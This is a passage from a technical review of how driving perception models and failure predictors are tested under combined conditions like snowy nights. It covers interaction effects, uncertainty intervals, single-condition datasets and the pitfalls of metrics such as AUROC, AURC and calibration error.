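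| Average reliable distance, metres | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| Car, YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| Pedestrian, DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| Pedestrian, YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

In rain, darkness cuts the distance at which DyHead reliably detects the car by about two-thirds. But the recordings include no clear night, so the effect of darkness without rain is unknown, and the interaction between the two cannot be calculated.

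The other three scores can be used to calculate how far away a detector would have to detect the car on a clear night for the combination to be worse than additive or multiplicative. For DyHead, the combination is worse than additive if that distance is more than 21.5 + 71.0 − 66.0 = 26.5 metres, and worse than multiplicative if it is more than 23.2 metres. For YOLOX, the corresponding distances are 44.5 and 33.1 metres. Headlights on a dry road could well let DyHead detect a car from beyond 26.5 metres, but the outcome for YOLOX is harder to guess.

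With the street lamps on, four of the five detectors could reliably detect the car from farther away, but all five had to be closer to reliably detect the pedestrian. "Night" is therefore too broad a category for this test. Jiang and colleagues used one car, one dummy and one track, so the difference between the car and pedestrian results could be due to something as specific as the way the lamps lit the dummy.

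The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain, and pilot tests showed that the poncho produced a halo that made the dummy easier to see. Jiang and colleagues kept the poncho on in dry weather too, so it does not confound the comparison of rain with clear weather. But a pedestrian in a dark coat would probably be harder to detect. The amount of rain is unclear, because the main text gives 64 mm per hour and the supplement gives nominal rates of 20 and 40.

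Some scores were too low to show an interaction. On the rainy night without lamps, all five segmentation models had a reliable distance of zero for the pedestrian. Once a score is zero, another condition cannot lower it, even if it makes the scene harder. A tester could keep the scores above zero by using a larger or closer target, but the result would then apply only to easier targets.

Two more recordings, one on a dry night with street lamps and one on a dry night without them, would complete the grid for rain and lighting. Testing snow would require a separate set of recordings.

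### How uncertain the result is

All of these calculations treat the scores as exact, but a cell with few images gives only a rough estimate. The MUSES test split that Brödermann and colleagues created has about 75 images of snowy nights. Suppose a detector fails on 40% of them, with a failure defined as missing at least one labelled object. The 95% interval for the failure rate is then

±1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 75) = ±11 percentage points,

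so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 51%.

This formula assumes that the images are independent. Images from the same drive share the same snowfall and often the same street, so a detector that fails on one is more likely to fail on another. With m images per drive and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 75 images came from ten drives (m = 7.5) and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 1 + 6.5 × 0.3 = 2.95. The interval would widen to ±19 points, about as wide as with 25 independent images.

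An interaction is less certain still, because it combines the errors of four cells. Suppose the detector fails on 10% of clear days, 25% of clear nights, 20% of snowy days and 40% of snowy nights. The additive rule predicts 35% for snowy nights, so the interaction is 5 points. The four cells have about 150, 75, 100 and 75 test images in MUSES. For an additive interaction, the variances of the four failure rates add up:

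±1.96 × √(0.09/150 + 0.1875/75 + 0.16/100 + 0.24/75) = ±17 points.

The data are consistent with snowy nights being anywhere from 12 points better than expected to 22 points worse. If images within each cell were as correlated as in the ten-drive example, the interval would widen to ±30 points.

The multiplicative rule does not settle whether snow and night make each other worse. It predicts that the detector succeeds on 66.7% of snowy-night images, and the actual 60% is 0.90 times that. If the images are independent, the 95% interval for this ratio is about 0.70 to 1.16, which includes 1, the value that would mean no interaction.

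Narrowing the interval for the additive interaction to ±5 points would take about 1,040 independent images in each cell. Even then, a 5-point interaction would be barely distinguishable from zero.

Large interactions are easier to establish. For Mallak and Maalouf's BLIP-2 policy, the additive interaction between city and night was 32 points. With 100 independent episodes per cell, the interval around that estimate would be roughly ±13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, episodes from the same recorded drive are probably correlated, and a larger sample would not remove a difference between routes.

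A tester can reduce the uncertainty without more images by using the same places in all four conditions. A street with confusing shop windows may raise the failure rate in every condition, but most of that effect cancels out in the additive interaction. In a simulator, the tester can render each scene in all four conditions, calculate the interaction for each scene and average the results. The tester can then calculate the interval from the variation between scenes, as long as scenes from the same street count as one group.

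There is no equally simple formula for mAP, so testers usually estimate its interval by resampling, a method called the bootstrap. From each cell, the computer draws whole drives at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original cell. If the same streets appear in every cell, it should draw a street's four recordings together. It then recalculates the four scores and the interaction, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing single images instead of drives would ignore the correlation and make the interval too narrow. The method also needs a reasonable number of drives. With only three rainy night sequences, as K-Radar may have, the computer keeps redrawing the same three roads, so the interval is of little use for judging performance on others.

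## What single-condition test sets can and cannot show

Measuring how two conditions such as night and snow interact requires scores with neither condition, with each one alone, and with both together. Many bad-weather tests include no data with both together. Some of their makers left it out on purpose, to keep the effects of different conditions separate.

### One condition per recording

The *ACDC* dataset has 1,000 labelled images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night. It allows only one of these conditions in each recording, so the foggy drives took place by day, without rain or snow. If every recording follows this rule, the dataset has no snowy nights. The drivers repeated each route on a clear day, but the original release has labels only for the bad-condition images, so testers cannot use it to score a model on clear days either.

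The subsets are less pure than the rule suggests. The snow images can show falling snow, snow on the ground or both, and these affect a camera differently. The camera was also in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A snow score therefore includes the effect of any drops and reflections on the glass, while a night score does not. A camera behind the windscreen will also see headlights shining through wet glass at night, which none of the subsets should contain.

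*ACDC* tabulates the number of labelled images of each condition in older segmentation datasets. All 326 images in Raincouver show rain and 95 of them show night, so it has 95 images of rainy nights, though they are labelled with only three classes. For BDD100K, the counts for fog, night, rain and snow add up to exactly the total of 1,346, so the table must count each of these images under only one condition. Any snowy night among them is therefore listed as either "night" or "snow".

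### One effect at rising strength

In a corruption suite, software applies one artificial effect at a time to ordinary images. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, applied eight effects at three strengths each to images from nuScenes, a driving dataset. Their suite, RoboBEV, includes darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and the loss of whole cameras. They tested 33 models, most of which combine the views from a car's cameras into a single overhead picture of its surroundings. The table shows what share of its normal detection score each of four models kept.

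| Share of normal score kept, % | All eight effects | Dark | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 70.8 | 66.0 | 92.6 | 45.3 |
| PETR (VoVNet version) | 65.0 | 50.7 | 81.4 | 57.9 |
| SOLOFusion (fusion version) | 64.5 | 48.8 | 83.3 | 25.6 |
| BEVerse (tiny version) | 48.6 | 12.7 | 59.6 | 13.8 |

PETR and SOLOFusion are almost level on average, but PETR keeps more than twice as large a share of its score in snow. Anyone choosing a model for northern winters needs separate results for each condition.

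Even those columns don't show which model to use on snowy nights. DETR3D keeps more of its score in the dark, while PETR keeps more in snow. If the two losses multiplied, DETR3D would keep 30% of its score and PETR 29%, so a small difference in how the effects interact would determine which model does better. Testing every combination of three darkness levels and three snow levels would add only nine settings to the existing 24, although the software would have to add the effects in a realistic order.

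Xie and colleagues also tested real images. A detector trained only on daytime images scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night, a loss of 78%. Training it with the artificial effects raised the night score to 0.125, which suggests that the effects have something in common with real darkness. The detector still lost about two-thirds of its daytime score.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, looked for the point at which a detector starts to fail. They took 100 photographs and raised one effect at a time from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. For each photograph x, the first failure is

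min{i : M(xᵢ) differs from M(x)},

where xᵢ is the photograph with the effect at strength i, and M gives the detector's best detection. The score for each effect is the average over all the photographs.

Darkening hardly affected the four detectors, which first failed at an average of 88.5% to 98.8% strength, compared with 12.5% to 36.5% for snow. But the percentages have no physical unit, so 90% darkness is not necessarily more severe than 20% snow. Pettersen and Zhu say someone still has to match the strengths to real measurements, such as visibility in metres. Their darkening also leaves out headlights.

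The first failure isn't a reliable limit either. In snow, the detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the first 2.5% step and then recovered as the strength rose, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software. A detector might therefore fail in the lightest artificial snow and succeed in heavier snow. They also suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous in fog above 70% strength, its average first failure. If the failures are spread evenly around that average, the detector has already failed on about half of the photographs by that strength.

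### Five clear-day detectors on ACDC

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on real images from ACDC without further training. They measured each detector's drop in mAP50 relative to its score on other clear images from BDD100K.

| Loss of mAP50, % | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Robustness index |
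|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 | 0.69 |

Night lowers every detector's score the most, and snow lowers it less than half as much. Pettersen and Zhu, using artificial effects, found that snow was worse than night. Differences in detectors and scoring may explain some of the disagreement, but darkening a daytime photograph also preserves its signal-to-noise ratio, so the real night images are better evidence about night.

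The size of the night loss depends heavily on a few large vehicles. The night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks, but mAP50 gives the four classes equal weight, so buses and trucks make up half of the score despite being less than 3% of the objects. The loss for trucks is 73% to 91%. For people it is 35% to 49%, which is still serious for anyone crossing an unlit road. In fog, the loss for people is 9% to 13%, even though the overall loss is close to zero.

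BDD100K is American and ACDC is Swiss, so the comparison also changes the roads and camera as well as the weather. Faster R-CNN scores 60.0 in Swiss fog and 55.9 on clear American days. Fog is unlikely to have helped, so the Swiss images are probably easier in some other way, and bad weather may lower scores more than the table shows. For the rain result, Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 images from ACDC, which has only 1,000 rain images, and do not explain the difference.

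The robustness index is the average score over the four bad conditions divided by the clear-day score. Mahin and colleagues call a detector "moderately robust" if its index is between 0.80 and 0.89. Faster R-CNN qualifies with 0.804, although it loses half of its score at night, because it did better in fog than in clear weather. If its fog score were capped at its clear-day score, its index would be 0.79, which is in the "moderately weak" band.

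An average over conditions can hide a severe failure in one of them. A detector that lost nothing in fog, rain and snow could lose 80% at night and still score 0.80 on the index. The index also gives fog and night equal weight, regardless of how often a car drives in each. Because ACDC has no combined conditions, a detector could fail on every snowy night without lowering its index.

### The missing score

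YOLO11m finds 55% of the labelled people on clear days, 36% on clear nights and 47% in daytime snow. These three scores do not determine how many it would find on snowy nights. The additive rule predicts 28% and the multiplicative rule predicts 31%, but the measurements give no reason to prefer either figure. Even if snow never makes people easier to detect at night, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 36%. A larger sample from the same three conditions would make the known scores more precise without narrowing that range much.

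A dataset that includes snowy nights has the same problem if its makers publish only an average for each factor. Here are two hypothetical detectors, with equal numbers of images in every cell:

| Score | Clear day | Clear night | Day snow | Night snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60 | 40 | 44 | 30 |
| Detector B | 52 | 48 | 52 | 22 |

Detectors A and B both average 52 by day, 35 at night, 50 in clear weather and 37 in snow. But on snowy nights, detector A scores 6 points higher than the additive rule predicts, and detector B scores 26 points lower.

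The reason is that the four averages contain only three independent pieces of information, because the day and night averages together have the same mean as the clear and snow averages. Three equations can't fix four unknown scores. Starting from detector A, a tester can take any amount t from the clear-day and snowy-night scores and add it to the other two:

60 − t, 40 + t, 44 + t, 30 − t.

If every score must be between 0 and 100, the same averages are consistent with any snowy-night score from 0 to 70. Assuming that clear days are the easiest combination and snowy nights the hardest narrows the range to 22–35, but the additive interaction can still be positive or negative.

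MUSES includes images of combined conditions such as snow at night, but Brödermann and colleagues report scores by weather and by time of day separately, both overall and, in the appendix, for each of the 19 classes. Readers cannot calculate exact scores for the combinations from these figures, partly because panoptic quality (PQ) is not an average over images. For example, about 60% of the test images show day and 40% show night, so a weighted average of the camera-only model's day and night scores, 49.4 and 39.4, would be 45.4, but its actual overall score is 46.9.

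A score of zero in one condition does determine the score in the combined condition. The camera-only model scores zero on trucks at night, so it matched no trucks in the night images, including the snowy ones. There were probably few trucks to find, but the reasoning holds for any class with a score of zero.

Tests that gradually strengthen one effect at a time leave a similar gap. With darkness on one axis and snow on the other, the strengths at which a detector first fails form a curve. Single-condition tests find only its ends, which Pettersen and Zhu's averages for YOLOv11s put at about 90% darkness without snow and 15% snow without darkness. If the curve is a straight line, 45% darkness halves the amount of snow the detector can tolerate, but if darkness has no effect until it is almost complete, that amount barely changes. Backscatter could also bend the curve towards zero, so that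 a little of each causes a failure. In steps of 2.5%, testing the two axes takes 81 versions of each photograph, and testing every combination takes 41² = 1,681.

### Why test one condition at a time

Single-condition sets are still worth building. ACDC's fog images come from daytime drives, so darkness cannot be the reason a detector does badly on them. An engineer can then look for a remedy for fog. On a foggy night, a detector could miss a pedestrian because of the fog, the darkness or the glow around the headlights, and a remedy for one might not help with the others.

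Scores for a single factor can also show where a loss comes from. In Brödermann and colleagues' class scores, sky and vegetation account for 46% of the camera-only model's 10-point loss at night. The score for people falls only from 34.8 to 32.6. The model probably has trouble telling black trees from a black sky, which matters much less to a driver than missing a pedestrian. Unlike Mahin and colleagues' detectors, this model was trained on night images, which may be why its score for people falls so little.

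Single-condition test sets are also easier to record, because snowy days and clear nights are both more common than snowy nights, and a team can choose when to film the clear nights. Labelling an ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average and a MUSES image took 4.6, but the MUSES annotators also had to separate individual objects.

A single-condition test set has fewer cells to fill, so each can have more images. ACDC has 500 test images per condition, while MUSES has about 75 of snowy nights. If the failure rate is 40% and the images are independent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for each ACDC condition and 11 for snowy nights in MUSES. But a test set can include combinations without losing this much precision. Spreading ACDC's 2,000 test images evenly over the eight cells in MUSES would give each cell 250 images and a margin of 6 points.

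A bad result in one condition can also make the combined test unnecessary. If a detector finds only 36% of people on clear nights, the maker already has enough reason not to use it on dark roads with pedestrians, however well it works in snow. The combined test becomes important once the separate results are good enough that the maker might consider allowing both conditions.

### Whether good results carry over

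In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that methods that help in single conditions also help in combinations. They evaluated 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, with more than 100,000 models. The task was image classification, and the images included simple shapes, faces, wildlife, satellite images and tumour tissue.

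One study tested models under three kinds of shift between training and test data, both alone and combined. In a spurious correlation, two things go together in training but not in the test, as when every square in the training set is red. In low data drift, some values are rare in training, and in an unseen data shift they are absent. Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones, but when a model already faced a spurious correlation, adding another shift made almost no difference. If adding snow to darkness also made almost no difference, a model's score on clear nights would be a good guide to its score on snowy nights.

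Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with the others. Pretraining and simple random alterations of the training images worked especially well. This is a reason to use single-condition sets to choose between training methods, even though such sets can't measure the miss rate on a snowy night.

The evidence for night with snow is indirect, however. For a detector trained on clear days, the combination is an unseen shift in two attributes at once, but Jeon and colleagues combined different kinds of shift instead of applying one kind to several attributes. Their comparison of one, two and three shifts also relies mainly on two datasets, one of simple shapes and one of faces.

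An experiment in *ACDC* shows that, in driving, a method's benefits do not always carry over from one kind of image change to another. It tested methods that use unlabelled images to adapt a segmentation model to new conditions. Researchers had mostly tested these methods on the change from synthetic to real images. A model trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear daytime street images, scored 38.0 mIoU on ACDC without adaptation. FDA raised this to 45.7, but AdaptSegNet lowered it to 33.4 and ADVENT to 32.7. Jeon and colleagues did not include this type of method, so their result does not contradict this one.

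Results from a single-condition test set may also fail to hold when the same condition is slightly more severe. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to images of handwritten digits. They trained models on clean images and images with the lowest level of noise, then tested them on all the levels. The small networks that did best at level 4 lost more than 10% of their accuracy at level 5.

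The ranking of methods could also change. With a larger network, ordinary training and a method called spectral decoupling had similar accuracies at noise level 4, 97.4% and 97.8%. At level 6 they scored 54.8% and 76.5%. Someone who tested only up to level 4 would have had little reason to prefer one to the other. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in small photographs they had made both darker and noisier, which is closer to what happens at night.

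Images of digits are very different from traffic scenes, but the finding matters for snow because the same snowfall is a stronger shift after dark, when light from the headlights must pass through the snow twice. A detector that works in a snowfall by day may already be near the point where its performance drops sharply.

### Transfer between Cityscapes, ACDC and MUSES

ACDC keeps its conditions separate and MUSES combines them, but comparing a model's scores on the two may not show how much combining conditions affects performance. Brödermann and colleagues trained the same segmentation model separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three.

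| mIoU | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on ACDC | Tested on MUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Cityscapes | 83.7 | 65.7 | 58.9 |
| Trained on ACDC | 70.9 | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Trained on MUSES | 73.1 | 72.0 | 77.1 |

The Cityscapes-trained model scores 6.8 points lower on MUSES than on ACDC. Fog, rain and snow at night make up 30% of the MUSES test images. If mIoU were a simple average over images, and the model did as well on the other 70% as on ACDC, a score of about 43 on the combined conditions would account for the whole gap. Such a score is possible, but there are other explanations for the gap.

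Most importantly, the MUSES labels cover harder regions. The MUSES annotators had lidar and event-camera data, so they could label regions that ACDC's annotators might have left blank, and a model loses points for mistakes only in labeled regions. In MUSES, adding the second-stage labels lowered another model's PQ by 11.1 points. The effect on this comparison is probably smaller, because PQ is a different score and ACDC also has second-stage labels, but an effect of 6.8 points would account for the entire gap.

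The two test sets also differ in their mix of conditions. Night makes up 40% of the MUSES test images and 25% of ACDC's, which probably lowers the MUSES score, but a fifth of the MUSES images show clear days, which should raise it.

The ACDC-trained model offers a closer test because its training data includes both night and snow, but not together. On MUSES, it scores 10.2 points below the MUSES-trained model, while on ACDC the MUSES-trained model scores only 4.3 points below it. One would expect this asymmetry if training on single conditions did not fully prepare a model for combinations.

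Better training labels explain part of the difference. When the MUSES model was trained only on first-stage labels, its score on ACDC fell by 2.0 points, which widened its deficit from 4.3 to 6.3 points. The remaining 3.9-point difference between the two directions could come from the combined conditions, the cameras, the streets or the harder labels in the MUSES test.

Comparing cells within MUSES would remove most of these differences. A tester could run the Cityscapes-trained model on the 1,750 images with public labels and score all eight cells separately. The camera and labelling method would be the same, although the streets would still vary. Labels that needed extra data are more common at night, so the tester should calculate each score twice, once with all labelled pixels and once without those the dataset marks as difficult. If snowy nights fell short of the expected score only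 in the first calculation, the shortfall would come from pixels that people could not label from the camera image alone.

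## Scoring a failure predictor on a combined-condition test

A failure predictor gives each output of the perception model an alarm score, and the car responds when the score passes a threshold. Testing one on snowy nights takes the same labelled images as testing the perception model, but the tester has to settle several things before looking at the results:

1. Fix the perception model.
2. Define a failure, and mark every output in the test as a failure or a success.
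3. Calculate the alarm scores without using the labels.
4. Freeze the predictor and its threshold, using only familiar data.
5. Score each cell separately.

### Fixing the model and defining a failure

Some predictors change the model they monitor. Dropout, for example, alters some predictions and therefore which ones are failures. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found a case where this misled researchers. ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate whether a classifier is right, had a higher AUROC than dropout on two collections of small photographs. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, possibly by preventing the failures that were easiest to detect. On one collection, CIFAR-100, an average of 6.7% of the predictions accepted with dropout were wrong, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet. The simplest way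 to avoid the problem is to run every predictor on the same detector.

The definition of a failure can change the result as much as the choice of predictor. For segmentation, the simplest definition is a misclassified pixel. Each image has millions of pixels, but a pedestrian 40 metres away might fill only a thousand. A predictor can therefore score well by flagging errors along the blurred edges of trees, even if it misses errors on the pedestrian.

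For object detection, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) counts an image as a failure if the detector misses anyone in it. This is closer to what matters on the road, but it makes the failure rate depend on how many people are in the image. Suppose a detector finds 90% of objects in all weather and misses each one independently. The MUSES images contain about 2 objects each in fog and 12 in rain, so the detector would miss at least one object in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the fog images and 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% of the rain images. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing label may be too coarse and suggest predicting the number of misses instead.

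A tester can also set an accuracy limit and count any image on which the model's accuracy falls below it as a failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly describes a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. The limit is a judgement, and accuracy hardly differs between images just above and just below it, so the tester should choose it before seeing any scores and repeat the analysis with one or two other limits.

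*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) counts wrong pixels as failures of the perception model and disengagements, when a human has to take over, as failures of the whole car. Disengagements include failures that no image label would show, but they also depend on the driver. A nervous driver may take over earlier on a snowy night even if the car is driving safely.

None of these definitions depends on whether the image is unfamiliar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor that identifies unfamiliar images perfectly. One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary photographs and 80.4% of artificially brightened ones. With equal numbers of each, about four in five alarms would be false if the monitor flagged exactly the brightened photographs. It would also miss about a quarter of the classifier's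 errors, which occurred on ordinary photographs.

Comparisons between monitors also changed. Across 54 tests, a monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors, but had no clear lead in catching unfamiliar images. Detecting a shift is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which uses non-driving data, standard shift detectors fired on all eight tasks, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the size of the loss.

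### Obtaining the score and freezing the threshold

The usual baseline is the model's confidence. For a segmentation model, this is the highest class probability at each pixel, and the alarm score is one minus that. A detector gives no confidence score for an object it missed, so Zimmermann and colleagues compare the detector's internal features with those of the pretrained model DINO and raise an alarm when the two do not match.

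Rounding can lower even the baseline's measured performance. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, so those predictions could no longer be ranked against each other. For one classifier, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

The threshold should come from familiar images that the perception model did not train on, because models make unusually few mistakes on their training images. One of Guérin and colleagues' classifiers got 127 of 50,000 training images wrong, or 0.25%, compared with 6.3% of new images. Zimmermann and colleagues set their threshold to give 5% false alarms on held-out familiar photographs, then applied it unchanged to drawings, paintings and bad-weather images. A car would also have to use a preset threshold on its first snowy night, because nobody would have labelled that night's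 images.

A threshold fixed before testing may not keep the error rate below its target when conditions change. Jaeger and colleagues chose a threshold meant to keep errors among accepted predictions below 15%. It worked on familiar test images, but the error rate rose past the limit as they corrupted the images more heavily. A test that picks a new threshold for each condition would not reveal this failure.

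### What each measure leaves out

AUROC compares every failure with every success:

AUROC = P(failure scores higher) + ½ P(tie).

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every alarm score by the same amount on snowy nights would leave it unchanged, but the frozen threshold might then flag every image. AUROC is also unaffected by how often the model fails.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection (often written FPR@95) is the share of successes that a monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of failures. It describes performance at that threshold only. Finding the threshold for snowy nights requires labelled data from snowy nights, so a car with a threshold fixed in advance may do worse than the score suggests.

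FPR@95 also has two meanings. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes the BRAVO challenge, a competition for driving segmentation models. For segmentation errors, the challenge treats correct pixels as the ones to detect, so its FPR@95 is the share of wrong pixels that remain when the threshold keeps 95% of the correct ones. The winning model's 38.8% is therefore a rate of missed failures, not false alarms. For unknown objects, the challenge uses the ordinary meaning.

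A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the share of accepted outputs that are failures, against coverage, the share of outputs the monitor accepts. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Unlike AUROC, AURC improves when the model fails less often, which is why Jaeger and colleagues recommended it.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, later found a flaw in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), described in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). A failure that the predictor ranks as most trusted counts at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is a large part of the few outputs accepted. If a predictor ranks 1,000 outputs from most to least trusted, a failure in first place adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in 500th place.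 In one comparison, a few such failures out of 446 made the better predictor look worse, and many of their images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Snowy-night test sets probably have more label errors than most, so AURC is a risky choice for them.

Traub and colleagues' alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted failures by all outputs instead of only the accepted ones. A failure in first place then counts about twice as much as one in 500th. If a is the model's accuracy,

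AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The second term is the score of a perfect predictor. If the perception model fails on 60% of snowy-night images, that term is 0.18, and a predictor with an AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.216 in total. Most of the score therefore comes from the perception model's failure rate. Both areas also average over coverage levels that no car would use, such as accepting one image in ten.

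Expected calibration error (ECE) needs a score that claims to be a probability. The tester sorts the outputs into bins by stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b of the N outputs fall in bin b. Opposite errors in different conditions can cancel. If a model states a confidence of 0.7 throughout, but is right 90% of the time on clear days and 50% on snowy nights, its ECE over equal numbers of both is zero.

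In BRAVO, the model that scored best at finding errors was a badly calibrated ensemble. Its AUROC of 0.925 was the best in its table, but its expected calibration error (ECE) of 52.7% was among the worst. Another model had an ECE of 1.7% and an AUROC of 0.892.

### The same predictor at two failure rates

Suppose a predictor flags 80% of failures and 10% of successes, both on clear days and on snowy nights. Its AUROC is 0.85 in both conditions. The perception model fails on 5% of clear-day images and 60% of snowy-night images, and the tester has 1,000 of each.

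| | Clear day | Snowy night |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 600 |
| Failures caught | 40 | 480 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 120 |
| False alarms | 95 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 92% |
| Images accepted | 865 | 480 |
| Share of accepted images that fail | 1.2% | 25% |

On snowy nights, 92% of the alarms are correct, a much higher share than on clear days. But a quarter of the images that the predictor accepts are failures, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that perception worked. To reduce that fraction to its clear-day level at the same false-alarm rate, the predictor would have to miss no more than about 4 of the 600 failures.

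Rare failures cause the opposite difficulty. Kuhn's system predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with false alarms in less than 15% of the uneventful sequences. If one sequence in a hundred ended in a disengagement and the false-alarm rate were close to 15%, only about one alarm in 18 would precede a disengagement.

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is therefore a poor way to compare conditions, and so is the area under any curve that uses it. On BRAVO's AUPR-Error, the area under the curve of precision against the share of errors found, a random predictor's score equals the failure rate. The smallest version of the winning team's model beat the largest on this measure, 45.1 to 39.3, although the smallest had a slightly lower AUROC. Vu and colleagues suggest this may be simply because more accurate models make fewer errors, which are then harder to find.

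### Why pooled scores mislead

Now suppose a useless predictor gives every snowy-night image a score of 1 and every clear-day image a score of 0. Within either condition all the scores tie, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A tester who pools the 2,000 images has 650 failures and 1,350 successes, which make 877,500 pairs:

| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy night | Clear day | 570,000 | 1 |
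| Clear day | Snowy night | 20,000 | 0 |
| Same condition | Same condition | 287,500 | ½ |

The pooled AUROC is (570,000 + 143,750)/877,500 = 0.81. The predictor that catches 80% of failures in each condition has a pooled AUROC of 0.85, so the two predictors look almost equally good.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general rule:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-cell AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-cell AUROC,

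where λ is the share of failure–success pairs in which both come from the same cell. In the example, λ is 0.33 and the between-cell AUROC is 0.97. Bulut met the problem in research on language models, where the "cell" is a maths problem and the failure is a wrong answer. A predictor that read the model's internal signals after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but within problems it scored 0.496, no better than guessing. It had apparently learned which problems were hard.

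Pooling can also make a predictor look worse than it is. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) includes simulations of two sets of cases, each with a target AUROC of 0.7. The combined AUROC rose to 0.85 when one set had more positive cases and higher scores, but fell below the target when that set had higher scores and fewer positive cases. Pooling could similarly lower the AUROC of a monitor whose alarm scores drop in dark images.

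A clock and a snow sensor could provide the useful warning that a snowy night is dangerous, so a monitor that reads the image should do better. Bulut recommends comparing any predictor with a baseline whose only input is the problem. For driving, the only input would be the cell, and the alarm score would be that cell's failure rate.

Within-cell AUROC is usually lower than pooled AUROC, even for a good predictor, because the images in a cell are more alike. In a geological example from *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), distance to the nearest fault predicted the location of gold deposits with an AUROC of 0.89 across a whole region, but 0.79 within 20 km of a fault. Similarly, part of the AUROC in a snowy-night cell may come from separating flurries from blizzards. The tester can check this by splitting the cell by measured visibility.

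### Changes of ranking in FD-Shifts and BRAVO

FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, tests failure predictors for image classification on six main datasets. Its shifts from the training data include new varieties of familiar classes, new classes, and 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths. Jaeger and colleagues compared one classifier's ordinary confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

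| AURC, % (lower is better) | Corrupted images | Images of new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.6 | 18.5 |

The best method depends on the type of shift. No method consistently beat ordinary confidence across the whole benchmark, and methods designed to detect unfamiliar input led mainly when the images showed unrelated new classes. Night and snow are more like the corruptions, because they change how a pedestrian looks without changing its class, so any driving comparison should include ordinary confidence. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely beat such baselines at detecting failures.

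The ranking also depends on the measure. When Traub and colleagues re-scored FD-Shifts with AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three of the 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets, even without any shift.

In its tests with new classes, FD-Shifts leaves out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images to focus on the new ones. Testers should not copy this exception for snowy nights, because every failure in a cell should count in a driving test.

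BRAVO, which is closer to driving, scores segmentation models pixel by pixel on real images from ACDC and on street scenes with artificial raindrops, flare or strange objects. In BRAVO, "out-of-distribution" refers to unknown objects, not to bad weather. One team attached two different decoders, which turn features into pixel labels, to the same pretrained model.

| BRAVO result, % | Simple linear decoder | Mask2Former decoder |
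|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 77.6 | 78.2 |
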